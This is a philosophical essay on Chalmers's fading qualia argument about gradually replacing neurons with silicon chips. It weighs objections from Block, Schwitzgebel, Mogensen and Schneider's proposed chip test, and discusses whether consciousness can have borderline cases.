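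The last possibility is the most awkward for Chalmers, because healthy, rational people would be wrong all day about the color in much of their visual field. They would also have trouble finding out, since people who check whether something at the edge looks colored tend to look straight at it, which moves it to the center of their vision.

People who wrongly think they see color at the edge of their vision can't use that color either, while Joe can name the color of every scarf in the stands. They can also discover their mistake, but Joe gets the same answer however he checks. For example, if you stare at one spot while a friend slowly brings in a colored pencil from the side, you may see the pencil move well before you can name its color.

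Schwitzgebel has argued for years that people are poor judges of their own experience, and he restated his objection to Chalmers in *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025). But in a post from two months earlier, he says we can reliably tell by introspection whether we have an intense headache or are seeing a bright red shape near the center of the visual field. He thinks introspection is much less reliable about whether we constantly experience things we aren't attending to, such as the pressure of a shoe. Joe is wrong about a throbbing headache and about red uniforms he is staring at, which are the kinds of judgments that even Schwitzgebel trusts when people make them.

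The human evidence therefore contains no precedent for Joe, but both sides would expect that, because none of it comes from people whose brains are half silicon.

### Whether Joe is impaired

Block agrees with much of Chalmers's argument. He thinks a sudden loss of experience is very implausible, because brains work through circuits of many neurons and he knows of no accepted neural model in which destroying a single neuron has massive effects. He also accepts that Joe is substantially wrong about his own experience, but he denies that this is a problem. He thinks consciousness and cognition can diverge this much, and that calling the result counterintuitive is not an argument against it.

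Chalmers further argues that Joe makes this error although he has no "functional pathology". Block replies that Joe is impaired. An experience of pink normally enables a person to judge that they are seeing something pink, but Joe would deny that he is seeing pink. He counts as healthy only if pathology is a matter of functional organization alone, and Block sees no neutral reason to define it that way. Chalmers would seem to need functionalism to justify that definition, and "to appeal to functionalism in a defense of functionalism is question-begging".

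Chalmers could drop the phrase and list the conditions that make introspection unreliable in ordinary life, such as distraction and self-deception. Joe has none of them. Block replies that the list must allow for other conditions with the same effect, and that excluding whatever is wrong with Joe begs the question again. He thinks we can complete the list only by studying how experience produces judgments, which we can't do by reflection alone.

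Block illustrates the point with a theory he doesn't take very seriously. Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose propose that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes that form part of a cell's skeleton. Chips contain no microtubules, so if the theory were true, experience would decline as chips replaced the neurons, but Joe would go on talking just like Dave. People who accept the theory would expect Joe's error, and Block sees no reason why the thought experiment should make them give up the theory.

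The accuracy premise therefore has a problem under either sense of pathology. In Block's sense, it means that rational beings are generally right about their experience unless something stops their introspection from working. That is true, but it is hardly more than a definition, and it doesn't cover Joe. In Chalmers's sense, the premise does cover Joe, but then it needs evidence that the right pattern of causes makes introspection accurate whatever the parts are made of.

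Chalmers has some evidence that Joe's reports can be trusted. Patients who deny their blindness or paralysis have brain damage that disturbs processing, while Joe's processing is undisturbed. Doctors can link the damage to the denial without any theory of consciousness, so this evidence isn't circular. But it doesn't show whether introspection would also fail if the processing stayed the same and only the material changed.

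A process can also give false results while working as it should. Elsewhere in the book, Block points out that visual illusions happen when vision is functioning optimally. He borrows the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's example of an animal that sees a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away, and so runs sooner and may live longer. Joe's introspection could likewise be in good working order, in Chalmers's sense, and still be wrong.

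Block also has a positive reason to think that experience and judgment can separate. His book's main thesis is that perception and thought differ in kind. Perception represents things somewhat as pictures do and needs no concepts, while thought is more like language. Rationality consists mostly of reasoning, evaluating and deciding, so Joe could reason flawlessly even if his thinking were cut off from his experience.

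Block's most striking evidence comes from infants between 6 and 11 months old. They can tell colors apart almost as well as adults can, but without special training they fail to use color in reasoning, although they use location and kind of object in similar tasks. Block concludes that they consciously experience colors without being able to think about them. He has to infer that they are conscious of color, since nobody can ask them. Even if he is right, the infants make no judgments about their color experience, so they can't be wrong about it. Their case would show that an experience can be missing from a person's thoughts, which is considerably weaker than showing that a person's thoughts can contradict their experience.

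### Trusting Dave or distrusting Robot

In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel points out that anyone who already believes Robot's reports of vivid color doesn't need the argument. Chalmers wants to convince people who distrust those reports because they suspect that Robot could make them and feel nothing. But he asks these same people to be confident about Joe's reports, although the same organization produces Joe's reports and Robot's.

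Imagine the series in 100 stages again, with Dave at 0 and Robot at 100. This time, suppose experience ends before the last stage, so Robot feels nothing. We can then be fairly sure that the system at stage 80 feels nothing either, while the one at stage 75 may still have some faint experience. All three say that the uniforms look bright red. People who distrust Robot's report should distrust the report from stage 80 for the same reason. The system at stage 75 is only slightly different, so it isn't clear why they should believe its report.

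Reasoning from the other end of the series gives the opposite result. We trust Dave, and the system at stage 1 is almost exactly like him, so we should trust it too, and so on down to Robot. Schwitzgebel finds no basis in the argument for deciding whether to extend our trust in Dave toward Robot or our distrust of Robot toward Dave, or where to stop.

Chalmers could reply that Joe, unlike Robot, has some experience to report, so our reason for distrusting Robot doesn't apply to Joe.

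The reply would succeed if having some experience made a system's reports sensitive to that experience. But the reports are the same at every stage of the series. If experience ends before stage 80, the process that generates the reports keeps working in the same way. A driver whose fuel gauge reads full when the tank is empty will not rely on it when the tank is a tenth full. For Joe to be right about his experience at stage 75, his way of judging it would have to be reliable there but unreliable at stage 80, even though it works the same way at both stages.

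Chalmers could insist that this is the very absurdity he has been pointing out, and that we can avoid it by granting that Robot is conscious. That would avoid it, but the argument is a reductio, so we have to ask how surprising Joe's error is if we suppose that Robot feels nothing. In supposing that, we have already accepted that the reports can continue unchanged after the experience has gone, so it is not much more surprising that Joe is mistaken.

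### The same signal with or without red

Schwitzgebel uses a deliberately crude model to explain why the mistake would happen. In the model, a person has an introspection module, which he places in the pineal gland, near the middle of the brain. The module detects what the person is experiencing by querying other regions. It might, for example, query the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, about whether a red experience is happening there. The signal the lobe sends back determines the module's judgment.

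Now a surgeon replaces the occipital lobe with chips and leaves the module alone. By stipulation, the chips send exactly the signals the neurons would have sent. The module therefore receives the signal that normally accompanies red experience, and Joe judges that he is seeing red. If the silicon lobe produces no red experience, his judgment is false, even though the module's neurons are healthy and it has worked correctly.

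Someone who thinks experience needs living neurons can treat the possible replacements like this:

| Replaced by chips | Signal to the module | Joe's report | How that person can explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | the usual one for red | "bright red" | accurate introspection |
| occipital lobe | the same | "bright red" | a working module with a misleading signal |
| module | the same | "bright red" | a true report, though perhaps not real introspection |
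| both | the same | "bright red" | no red experience and perhaps no introspection |

The table shows that it may matter which half of Joe is silicon. If the surgeon starts with the module, Joe's reports stay true until the chips reach the visual areas that produce the experience.

In the model, red experience is assumed to occur in one region regardless of what the rest of the brain does with the signal, as local theories of visual experience hold. Schwitzgebel doubts that introspection is that simple, but he thinks the point also applies to more realistic accounts. The chips will supply the same inputs to whatever processes lead Dave to judge that he sees red, and if the experience is missing, those inputs will be misleading. He raises the same objection to Chalmers's argument about the switch.

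Schwitzgebel uses the model to answer the charge that Joe's error would be inexplicable. It doesn't show that the silicon lobe lacks experience, and he doesn't use it for that. Chalmers might point out that an error can have an explanation and still be unlikely. But if silicon can't support experience, this error would follow automatically from the way the surgeon designed the chips.

### The chip test

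The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed using gradual replacement as an actual test of whether silicon can support consciousness. *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020) describes the procedure. Surgeons suppress the activity of one small part of a person's brain and let a chip do its work. The person then introspects and reports whether any part of their experience has disappeared. If they notice a loss, the procedure stops. If not, the surgeons move on to the next part. If the surgeons reach the end and the person has noticed no loss, Schneider concludes that the chips support consciousness.

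In Schneider's test, each chip must be smaller than any region that a serious theory regards as the basis of consciousness, so that a loss would appear bit by bit while the person could still report it. Only a long record of failures would count against silicon, because a single failure may come from a badly made chip. Schneider also excludes "sham" chips, built deliberately to send false signals to the rest of the brain.

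Schneider worries that a fully silicon person might claim to be conscious and not be, so she doesn't accept that person's word, but she does accept the word of people partway through the replacement. Udell and Schwitzgebel object that this combination is unstable, whatever one thinks introspection is. Some philosophers hold that a genuine introspective judgment contains the experience it is about and so can't be wrong about it. They should say that a fully silicon person without experience isn't introspecting at all, and should then wonder whether a half-silicon person is. Others hold that introspection is an ordinary fallible process, and they should wonder whether it has started to fail in a half-silicon person. Optimists about silicon have neither worry, but they don't need Schneider's test because they already think silicon can support consciousness.

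Replacing the brain gradually doesn't make its reports more reliable. Udell and Schwitzgebel remark that gradual change can even make mistakes easier. If the lights in a room dimmed by a thousandth every minute, people reading there might not notice until they could hardly see the page.

A short calculation shows how little a successful test could tell us. E is the hypothesis that the chips support experience, and R is the person's report that nothing has been lost. By Bayes's rule,

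odds of E after R = odds of E before R × P(R | E) / P(R | not E)

If the chips duplicate the neurons exactly, the person says the same thing whether or not E is true. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore 1, and the odds of E don't change. If the test involved a perfect isomorph like Joe, everyone could predict the report in advance, so hearing it should not change anyone's mind.

Schneider's chips are not perfect isomorphs. She thinks silicon will certainly differ from neurons at a small enough scale, so the people in her test might report a loss. Suppose people report no loss 90 percent of the time when their chips support experience and 60 percent of the time when the chips don't. A report of no loss is then 1.5 times as likely if the chips support experience, so someone who began with even odds should become 60 percent confident that they do.

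But whenever a person reports a loss, some chip must have affected the rest of the brain differently from the neurons it replaced. Engineers would probably treat that as a fault and fix the chip. As they fixed more of these faults, the 60 percent would rise toward 90, or whatever the figure was for chips that do support experience. The test would therefore provide less evidence about experience as the chips improved.

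The test could still reveal something about function. Udell and Schwitzgebel suggest that it might suit theorists who think consciousness depends on certain features of organization at an intermediate scale. A silicon brain might copy a person's behavior while passing signals only forward, without the feedback found in human brains, and replacing one part at a time might expose that difference. But such a theorist would be using the test to find mistakes in the copy, having already decided what would make a good copy conscious.

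Chalmers argues that Joe would be unlikely to be wrong about his own experience. He isn't running a test or treating Joe's report as a measurement, but he needs the same confidence in a half-silicon person's introspection as Schneider does, so the objection applies to both.

### Support for the premise from elsewhere

Suppose someone thinks it 50 percent likely that Robot is possible and feels nothing, gives a sudden loss 5 percent, and is certain that the series is possible. By the earlier limit on an opponent's confidence, they must give fading at least 45 percent. If they had given it only 5 percent, at least one of their estimates has to change. Chalmers wants them to become less confident that Robot feels nothing. But they could instead become more confident that experience fades, because Joe's error is what they should have expected if Robot feels nothing. The limit doesn't favor either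 change, so Chalmers needs a reason to think fading improbable that doesn't depend on already doubting that absent qualia are possible.

Simplicity may be a reason to trust these reports. "Rational conscious beings are generally right about their experience" is a simpler generalization than one limited to beings made of neurons. We don't usually restrict a generalization to cases that share every feature of the observed ones. All the people whose introspection psychologists have studied lived on Earth, but nobody doubts that an astronaut on Mars could tell whether she had a headache. Schwitzgebel concedes that treating Dave, Joe and Robot alike would be more elegant, but replies that the argument is addressed to people who suspect that nature is inelegant in exactly this respect.

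This seems right as a description of the audience, but a suspicion isn't evidence. Simplicity is a respectable reason for preferring one law to another, but it supports organizational invariance directly. If a law without a clause about neurons is more probable because it is simpler, we can conclude that Robot is probably conscious without considering Joe. Joe's error also adds no further complication for a biological theorist who has accepted the clause about neurons, because it follows from that clause.

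In the post on theories of consciousness, Schwitzgebel explains why more research on people wouldn't easily settle the matter. In humans, the features that might matter to consciousness occur together, and we can't vary them one at a time. If scientists found that some feature X always went with consciousness in people, they would have shown this only for beings that share the rest of human biology. The same holds if X is the ability to judge one's own experience reliably.

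An example that Block uses for another purpose shows the difficulty. A light that flickers between red and green 12 times a second looks yellow. If the stimulus is too degraded for a person to see consciously, the brain still registers the red and green flicker, and any influence on which button the person presses would favor the one marked "red & green". A person who sees the light consciously presses "yellow". Block infers that the conscious part of the perception made the difference to which button the person pressed.

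If he is right, experience helps cause people's judgments. But the brain also processes a clearly visible light differently from a degraded one. Joe's chips would copy that difference, so he too would press "yellow", whether the light looked vivid, faint or like nothing at all. The experiment can show that conscious and unconscious perception affect people differently, but not which of the accompanying physical features the experience depends on.

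Another defense appeals to skepticism. If Joe can be so wrong without any sign of it, perhaps we should doubt our own reports too, since Joe is no less sure than we are, at least in the functional sense. Few biological theorists would want to go that far, because their own vivid experience convinces them that neurons can produce it. They can answer that their experience justifies their belief in it, and that Joe has no such experience to justify his. Chalmers can't easily object, because he gives much the same answer about his zombie twin.

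A stronger link between experience and judgment would rule out Joe's error. If being disposed to judge an experience vivid is part of what makes it vivid, then Joe's colors are as vivid as Dave's. But this makes vividness depend on function, which the biological theorist denies, so appealing to such a link assumes the conclusion. A link that need only hold in people made of neurons would not settle whether Joe is mistaken.

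The argument still has force against some opponents. A person might believe both that silicon can't feel and that any conscious, clear-headed being, whatever it is made of, must be able to tell roughly what it is experiencing. Joe's case shows that these beliefs are inconsistent unless experience can vanish suddenly or the series is impossible. Someone who firmly held the second belief for independent reasons would have good reason to give up the first. Block never held the second belief, and Schwitzgebel thinks that nobody who doubts Robot's reports should rely on it.

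Schwitzgebel nevertheless accepts something close to Chalmers's conclusion. He and Jeremy Pober argue that the universe probably contains many behaviorally sophisticated species built in very different ways, and that it would be suspiciously lucky if ours were among the few with the right material for consciousness. *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* calls this argument Copernican. It doesn't require an exact copy of a human brain or trust in what a half-replaced brain reports.

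## Whether there is a fact about how conscious it is

The series from Dave to Robot looks like the sorites paradox. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap. Applying that rule 999,999 times implies that a single grain is a heap. Similarly, one could argue that Dave is conscious, that replacing one neuron never makes a conscious system unconscious, and that Robot is therefore conscious. Nobody should accept this argument, because the same reasoning leads to the false conclusion that one grain is a heap.

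Chalmers insists that his argument isn't a sorites, and he is right about its form. He objects to a fading series because it would include Joe, who would be conscious but wrong about nearly everything he experienced. The heap has no counterpart to Joe, since a pile halfway between a large heap and a single grain is a smaller heap, which nobody finds absurd. Chalmers is also willing to suppose that experience fades almost to nothing before one more chip ends it, though Mogensen notes that elsewhere in *The Conscious Mind* Chalmers calls it odd that a system of n elements could not be conscious when one of n + 1 elements could.

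Vagueness may still matter to the argument. Chalmers says that Dave's vivid experience must either vanish suddenly or fade. This assumes that every system in the series has a definite amount of experience, even if it is zero. Mogensen denies that the systems in the middle do.

### A brain that turns into something else

Let E be exactly the experience Dave has at the game, with its bright uniforms and loud crowd. Mogensen holds that systems near Dave determinately have E and systems near Robot determinately have no experience. For a system in between, it is indeterminate whether it has E, but it determinately has no other experience. On this view, no system in the series determinately has a faded experience, such as seeing tepid pink or hearing a distant rumble.

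This follows naturally from one kind of biological theory, on which an experience *is* a certain kind of brain activity, as water is H₂O. A clear, drinkable liquid made of some other molecule would not be water, and on this theory the same pattern of activity in silicon would not be an experience. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene describes conscious experience as involving "a coherent brain-scale assembly", in which widely separated groups of neurons synchronize and jointly encode one coherent state of affairs. (Dehaene sees no reason why a simulation of the right architecture couldn't be conscious.) Mogensen identifies E with one such pattern, N, and any different experience with a different pattern.

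The chips preserve the pattern N, so no system in the series has the pattern that would be an experience of pink. The replacements instead change whether N is a pattern of *brain* activity. The word "brain" has no exact boundary, so for a long stretch of the series there is no answer to whether the mix of cells and chips in Joe's head is a brain.

Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, one imperceptibly small piece at a time. At some point it becomes indeterminate whether a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of Plato there. An experience of pink in Joe's head would be like the bronze of Plato.

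The proposal suits people who think experience is identical with brain activity better than it suits dualists. It would be strange for a basic law of nature connecting neurons with experience to leave a case open because the use of the word "brain" is unsettled.

### Five ways to draw the line

On Mogensen's view, "Joe has E" is neither true nor false, which philosophers call a *truth-value gap*. One way to reason about such gaps is *supervaluationism*, which starts from the idea that we could make a vague word precise in several ways, called *sharpenings*, without misusing it. A sentence is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither.

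Suppose, as an invented example, that the series runs from 0 to 100 percent silicon in steps of 1 percent, and that "brain" has only five admissible sharpenings. These allow a brain to be at most 40, 45, 50, 55 or 60 percent silicon.

| Percent silicon | Sharpenings on which the system has E | "This system has E" |
|---|---|---|
| 0–40 | 5 of 5 | true |
| 41–45 | 4 of 5 | neither |
| 46–50 | 3 of 5 | neither |
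| 51–55 | 2 of 5 | neither |
| 56–60 | 1 of 5 | neither |
| 61–100 | 0 of 5 | false |

A system at 52 percent counts as a brain if the limit is 55 or 60, but not if it is 40, 45 or 50. It is therefore conscious on two of the five sharpenings. Some supervaluationists treat this proportion as a *degree of truth*, here 0.4. With a separate cutoff for nearly every neuron, the degree would fall almost smoothly. In that sense, consciousness would decrease gradually along the series without anyone's colors getting duller. On this view, it is less true that Joe has Dave's experience, whereas on Bostrom's proposal Joe has less experience than Dave.

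The claim of sudden loss "The system at 50 percent has E and the system at 51 percent doesn't" comes out true only if the limit is 50. It therefore fails on the other sharpenings, so it isn't true. The same goes for every other pair of neighbors, so one can't truly say of any particular step that vivid experience vanished there. But "Some system is the last one with E" is true, because it comes out true on all five sharpenings. If the limit is 40, the system at 40 percent is the last, if the limit is 45, the system at 45 percent is the last, and so on. The sentence is true even though no named system is determinately the last.

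Chalmers could fairly object that he finds it incredible that there could be a last vividly conscious system, followed by one with no experience. Mogensen acknowledges in a footnote that supervaluationists are committed to there being such a last system, and he offers a separate defense of sudden loss of experience for readers who dislike this.

The table also contains a sharp line between 40 percent, where it is determinate that the system has E, and 41 percent, where it no longer is. Supervaluationists usually answer that it is vague which sharpenings are admissible, so "determinately" is vague too. Even if that answer is unsatisfactory, the same problem arises for heaps and baldness, so it gives no special reason to doubt that consciousness is vague.

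On every sharpening, it is false that the system at 52 percent is conscious and wrong about how vivid its colors are, so it is not a counterexample to the premise that rational, conscious beings are generally right about their experience. If the limit is 55 or 60, the system has vivid experience, says so and is right. If the limit is lower, it has no experience, so it isn't a conscious being making a mistake. Mogensen's wording is about what a subject is in a position to *know*, which is more demanding because the system would judge its colors vivid even if it had no experience. Chalmers's premise requires only that the judgments be accurate.

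Joe may still declare that he is definitely conscious, which isn't true. Mogensen doesn't think this is a problem, because we have already supposed that Robot says the same thing falsely, and there are no uncontroversial cases of indeterminate consciousness to show how such systems usually describe themselves. This seems right. Joe's declaration is still odd, but Chalmers's argument requires a subject who is conscious and badly mistaken, and Mogensen's series doesn't contain one.

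### Boundaries that nobody can find

*Epistemicists*, such as the philosopher Timothy Williamson, reject truth-value gaps. They hold that vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot know. On their view, some number of grains makes a heap, but one grain fewer would not. There must then be a neuron whose replacement stops Dave's head from containing a brain. If experience is brain activity, his whole vivid experience of the game ends at that step.

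Mogensen accepts this consequence. He thinks that if brain activity is necessary for consciousness, and whether something is a brain can depend on one neuron, we need not be embarrassed to accept a sudden loss at that point. He uses the example of the sentence about Teru's yellow socks, written more and more faintly, to try to show how such a loss could make sense. The pencil marks are the *vehicle*, and the sentence's meaning is its *content*. The content stays the same until a little less pressure leaves no sentence on the page, and nobody thinks that its sudden loss requires a break in the laws of nature.

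Experiences have contents too. Dave's experience presents a yellow triangle of fabric on a player's jersey, but the experience itself is presumably neither yellow nor triangular. The vehicle of that content could therefore deteriorate along the series while the jersey kept looking just as yellow. Mogensen considers this better supported than the vividness equation of Sebastián and Martínez, because it relies only on general facts about contents and their vehicles.

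Joe would be unlikely to notice the deterioration. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore observed that when we try to attend to our experience of a blue sky, we end up attending to the blue. Some philosophers conclude that we can never be directly aware of an experience apart from what it presents. Mogensen needs only the weaker claim that such awareness is rare or difficult. Joe's experience presents the uniforms as bright red, just as Dave's does, so he is right about its content. If he overlooks the state of the experience apart from that content, he is missing something people often miss.

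The handwriting differs from Joe's brain in one important way. Each line on the page contains less graphite than the line above and is harder to read, whereas every signal in Joe's brain arrives at full strength and has its usual effects. A closer comparison would be a sentence whose graphite is replaced with gray ink, grain by grain. It would stay perfectly legible as a statement that the socks are bright yellow. At some point it would no longer be written in pencil, but we wouldn't expect it to lose its meaning.

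Mogensen allows that when the conscious vehicle ends, an unconscious one with a similar content may take its place, so Robot's chips might still represent the uniforms as bright red. But then only the claim that experience is brain activity, and not the example, explains why experience should end when the brain does. The example helps someone who already accepts that claim to answer the charge that a sudden loss of experience would be arbitrary or unintelligible, but it gives nobody else a reason to expect such a loss.

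The appeal to hidden boundaries helps people who believe that consciousness is all-or-nothing. If "brain activity" has a sharp but unknown boundary, experience can have the same boundary, and "conscious" need not be vague.

### Replacing the visual neurons first

Chalmers doesn't specify the order in which the surgeon replaces the neurons. If she replaced all the neurons that encode visual information and left the rest alone, then on a biological theory Joe would presumably hear the crowd and feel his headache but see nothing. He would still talk about the red uniforms. He would be determinately conscious and completely wrong about his vision, and the fading qualia argument would work as well as before.

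Mogensen has to deny that Joe loses his sight in this way, so he adopts what he calls *neural holism*. On this view, the activity that encodes a sound or a color is conscious only as part of an overarching pattern of brain activity that integrates information from across the brain. If Joe's overall pattern still counts as brain activity, he has Dave's entire experience, including the colors. If it doesn't, he has no experience. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is also indeterminate whether he has any part of E.

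This is a lot for a biological theorist to accept. Suppose that visual neurons make up 30 percent of Dave's brain (an invented figure), and keep the five cutoffs. Once the surgeon has replaced all the visual neurons, Joe is under every cutoff, so he determinately sees bright red, although no living neuron in his head has anything to do with color. If she had instead replaced the other 70 percent, Joe would be over every cutoff and would see nothing, although all his visual neurons were alive and firing exactly as before.

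On neural holism, Joe could not lose his sight and keep his hearing, even if a theorist gave some neurons more weight than others in deciding what counts as a brain. The view therefore fits poorly with the idea that neurons contain some special ingredient of experience. If color experience depended on microtubules in the visual cortex, for instance, it should disappear when they are removed.

Some people are blind because of damage to the visual cortex, and it would be absurd to deny that their experience is like a sighted person's with the visual part missing. Mogensen answers that his view doesn't commit him to denying this. These people's brains sustain an overarching pattern that lacks visual information, whereas Joe's overarching pattern includes visual information, all of which his chips carry.

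Joe's remaining neurons are still connected to one another and still encode the noise, the headache and his opinion of the referee. Their activity might therefore count as an overarching pattern of brain activity, with the chips as an artificial organ that feeds signals into it. If it does, Joe has Dave's experience without the colors. Mogensen has to maintain that the larger pattern, including the chips, is the one that matters. That may be defensible, since the larger pattern is what binds Joe's information together, but the observation that brains are integrated isn't enough to support it.

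### What holism rests on

Mogensen derives neural holism from a better-known view about experience itself:

1. A person's total experience at a moment is basic, and each part of it is conscious only because it belongs to some such total. (This is *phenomenal holism*.)
2. The total experience is an overarching pattern of brain activity.
3. Each part of the experience is the part of the pattern that encodes it.
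4. So each part of the pattern is conscious only as part of an overarching pattern of brain activity.

Phenomenal holism allows a headache to remain the same headache when a nearby crowd gets louder. Mogensen compares the headache to a sound wave that passes from air into water. It remains the same wave, though at each moment it is only a disturbance in the medium it is passing through.

Chalmers can't easily dismiss the view, because he accepts it. He and the philosopher Tim Bayne defended it in 2003, though he has since added some caveats. Mogensen concludes that Chalmers cannot use the fading qualia argument against biological theories. Chalmers would reject the identities in steps 2 and 3, but a *reductio* has to grant opponents their own theory before showing that it has implausible consequences.

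The main argument for phenomenal holism is that it explains the unity of consciousness. Dave has one experience that includes both red and noise, rather than a separate experience of each. Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, describes ordinary experience in a similar way. He thinks that even when a driver is absorbed in tomorrow's plans, it would feel different to be that driver without the road, the hardness of the seat or the hours since the last meal. He takes this broad "experiential profile" to be more basic than whatever the driver is attending to. But he also takes seriously the possibility that many animals have rather separate streams of sensory processing, and that integration evolved late. If so, neural holism might be true of Dave but not of brains in general.

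Someone might reject holism by appealing to the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's theory of vision. Lamme holds that visual experience arises from recurrent processing, in which signals travel back and forth within limited regions at the back of the brain, and that it requires no brain-wide pattern. On a biological version of this theory, replacing the visual neurons would remove Joe's experience of color and nothing else.

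Processing at the back of the brain need not be available to the systems people use to report what they see. Mogensen argues that theories like Lamme's therefore suggest that introspection can fail to match experience even in healthy people, which would undermine the accuracy premise. If defenders of Chalmers accept holism, Mogensen can say that Joe is never determinately wrong, but if they reject it for Lamme's reasons, they lose some of their grounds for thinking that Joe's error would be surprising.

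The dilemma is weaker than it looks. Local theories suggest that healthy people may see some things they cannot report. That is very different from Joe's case, in which a man with a silicon visual cortex describes a rich visual scene and experiences none of it. Mogensen also allows that there may be ways between the two horns. The philosopher Geoffrey Lee argues against holism without relying on a local theory, though Mogensen thinks his own version of holism is weak enough to escape Lee's objections.

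Biological theorists also disagree about holism. Block accepts a theory of vision much like Lamme's, so he can't use Mogensen's reply. He doesn't need it, because he rejects the accuracy premise outright.

### Can experience have borderline cases?

The truth-value-gap version of the reply requires borderline cases of consciousness, and many philosophers, including Chalmers, have the intuition that there are none. They compare consciousness to a light, which may be very dim but is either on or off. In *One reason I'm worried about my concept* (2009), Schwitzgebel wrote that he could picture a vague case of baldness, or of a half-melted bottle being in a backpack, but couldn't make sense of a vague case of experience. He now argues that such cases exist. As Schwitzgebel recalls in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), the philosopher Michael Tye used to think that consciousness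 was vague, but argues in his 2021 book that it can't be.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, sets out four options: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, there is a sharp line between conscious and unconscious systems, or there are borderline cases. He thinks most people who expect a natural explanation of consciousness will reject the first two, so he argues mainly against the sharp line. Nearly every candidate for the physical basis of experience comes in degrees. On one popular theory, for example, information becomes conscious when it is available widely enough in the brain, and there is no exact point at which "widely enough" begins.

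A gradual underlying change can have an abrupt effect, as when cooling water freezes. Schwitzgebel replies that when water turns to ice, many of its properties change together, so that it can be cut into blocks or support a coin. Falling asleep and going under anesthesia don't always involve so many changes at once. People dream in several stages of sleep, some patients have experiences under general anesthesia, and different brain networks change at different times. If experience still always switches on at an exact point, the switch need not make much difference to memory, attention or behavior, and experience then seems hardly to matter. Even water doesn't freeze instantly, so someone who rules out borderline cases altogether must posit a transition sharper than freezing.

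Perhaps only a speck of experience appears where consciousness begins. Schwitzgebel calls this the "luminous penny" view, because a person with one penny differs sharply from a person with none but can buy hardly anything more. He asks which animal would have so little experience. A lizard has complex vision, so if it is conscious at all, it would be odd for it to experience only a single gray dot. The same reasoning applies to ants and snails, and he says it led Chalmers in 1996 to look for the simplest experience in something as simple as a thermostat. Schwitzgebel expects brains to produce either a large, sudden change or the gradual arrival of something much richer than a speck. Mogensen's series is an example of the second, since the only experience that anyone in it might have is Dave's.

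This is a good argument that consciousness has borderline cases somewhere, if it has a natural basis that comes in degrees, but it doesn't show that Joe is one of them. Unlike the animals between a sponge and a human, the systems between Dave and Robot can all do the same things, so Chalmers could allow that a jellyfish is borderline while holding that everything with Dave's organization is as conscious as Dave. Biological theorists also have to be careful with Schwitzgebel's complaint about sharp lines, because in their version of the series experience disappears, whether sharply or not, without any change in memory or behavior.

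Mogensen counts Joe as borderline because "brain" is vague. He argues that insisting that consciousness is sharp comes close to begging the question against people who think consciousness is brain activity. In *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness*, Antony (2006) argues that if our concept of a conscious state is both sharp and correct, then common versions of functionalism and dualism are also false, because they too tie experience to complex properties.

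### The case for a sharp line

Most opponents of borderline consciousness appeal to the difficulty of imagining it. If we try to imagine being a borderline conscious snail, we imagine either some dim experience or none. Schwitzgebel answers that asking us to imagine a borderline state is paradoxical, because to imagine what a state is like, we have to imagine that it is determinately like something, and a borderline state isn't. He compares the attempt to looking for borderline bald men through a filter that shows only men who are definitely bald.

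Simon's argument in *Vagueness and Zombies* (2016) starts from ordinary vague words and doesn't rest on a failure of imagination. Suppose Al is 5 feet 10 inches tall in a room full of men of average height. Someone who knows this and has mastered the word "tall" can see *why* Al is a borderline case. Simon calls a description that shows why a case is borderline a *positive characterization*, and he claims that every borderline case has one. Merely stating that the case is borderline doesn't count.

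Suppose a physical description of Joe, such as "52 percent silicon, with Dave's organization", were a positive characterization of borderline consciousness. Then anyone who knew the description and had mastered the word "conscious" could work out that Joe was a borderline case, and therefore that he wasn't determinately a zombie. But if zombies are conceivable, no physical description allows anyone to work this out. Simon says the same about descriptions of falling asleep, of signals that reach almost enough of the brain, and of brains whose neurons have been moved apart. He thinks descriptions of what a state feels like don't help either. A person may hear a sound grow quieter until they can't tell whether they still hear it, but the experience could still end at an exact moment. Simon concludes that "conscious" has no borderline cases.

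Anyone who thinks zombies are inconceivable can reject the argument at that point. Others can ask why people who have mastered the word should be able to recognize every borderline case. Simon admits that competent speakers may be ignorant or mistaken about some cases. Whether a mixture of three parts water and one part lookalike is borderline water, for example, depends on how the word "water" works, which reasonable people disagree about. Perhaps "conscious" works like "water" and refers to a kind of brain activity we haven't yet identified. Simon replies that even someone who knew all the rules for using both words couldn't deduce facts about experience from physical facts.

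Schwitzgebel thinks this shows at most a limit in our concept of consciousness. In 1500, people might well have thought that lead shaded gradually into gold and that life had a sharp boundary. They were talking about real gold and real life, but gold turned out to have the sharper boundary.

Simon's conclusion also doesn't rule out what Mogensen needs. Simon uses "borderline case" only for cases of *vagueness*, which he distinguishes from other kinds of indeterminacy. He allows that a word could be indeterminate in ways that no ordinary speaker could be expected to detect, and he wouldn't call such a word vague. That kind of indeterminacy is enough for Mogensen. Borderline cases of "brain" can be characterized positively, for example as "half of its cells are chips." If having E is the same thing as having a certain pattern of brain activity, then whenever it is indeterminate whether Joe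 has the pattern, it is indeterminate whether he has E. To block this, Simon would have to challenge the identity, and the dispute would then be mainly about whether experience is physical rather than about vagueness.

Tye tries to keep a sharp line between conscious and nonconscious while accepting that the physical basis of experience is graded. He suggests that the smallest constituents of matter all have a bare, contentless consciousness, which he calls consciousness\*. On his account, humans have rich experiences because consciousness\* passes from their particles to representations that are poised to guide action. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* objects that it can be vague whether a representation is poised in this way, as Tye admits. It then seems arbitrary for one borderline arrangement to receive consciousness\* and a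 nearly identical one not to, which is the difficulty Tye set out to avoid.

The reviewer also explains why we might fail to imagine borderline experience even if it exists. Imagining a conscious state from the inside means putting oneself in a state that resembles it. If the original state is borderline, the imagining would be borderline too, and we could hardly expect to have it clearly in mind. The philosopher Geoffrey Hall has worked out in more detail how vagueness in consciousness could prevent definite knowledge of its borderline cases.

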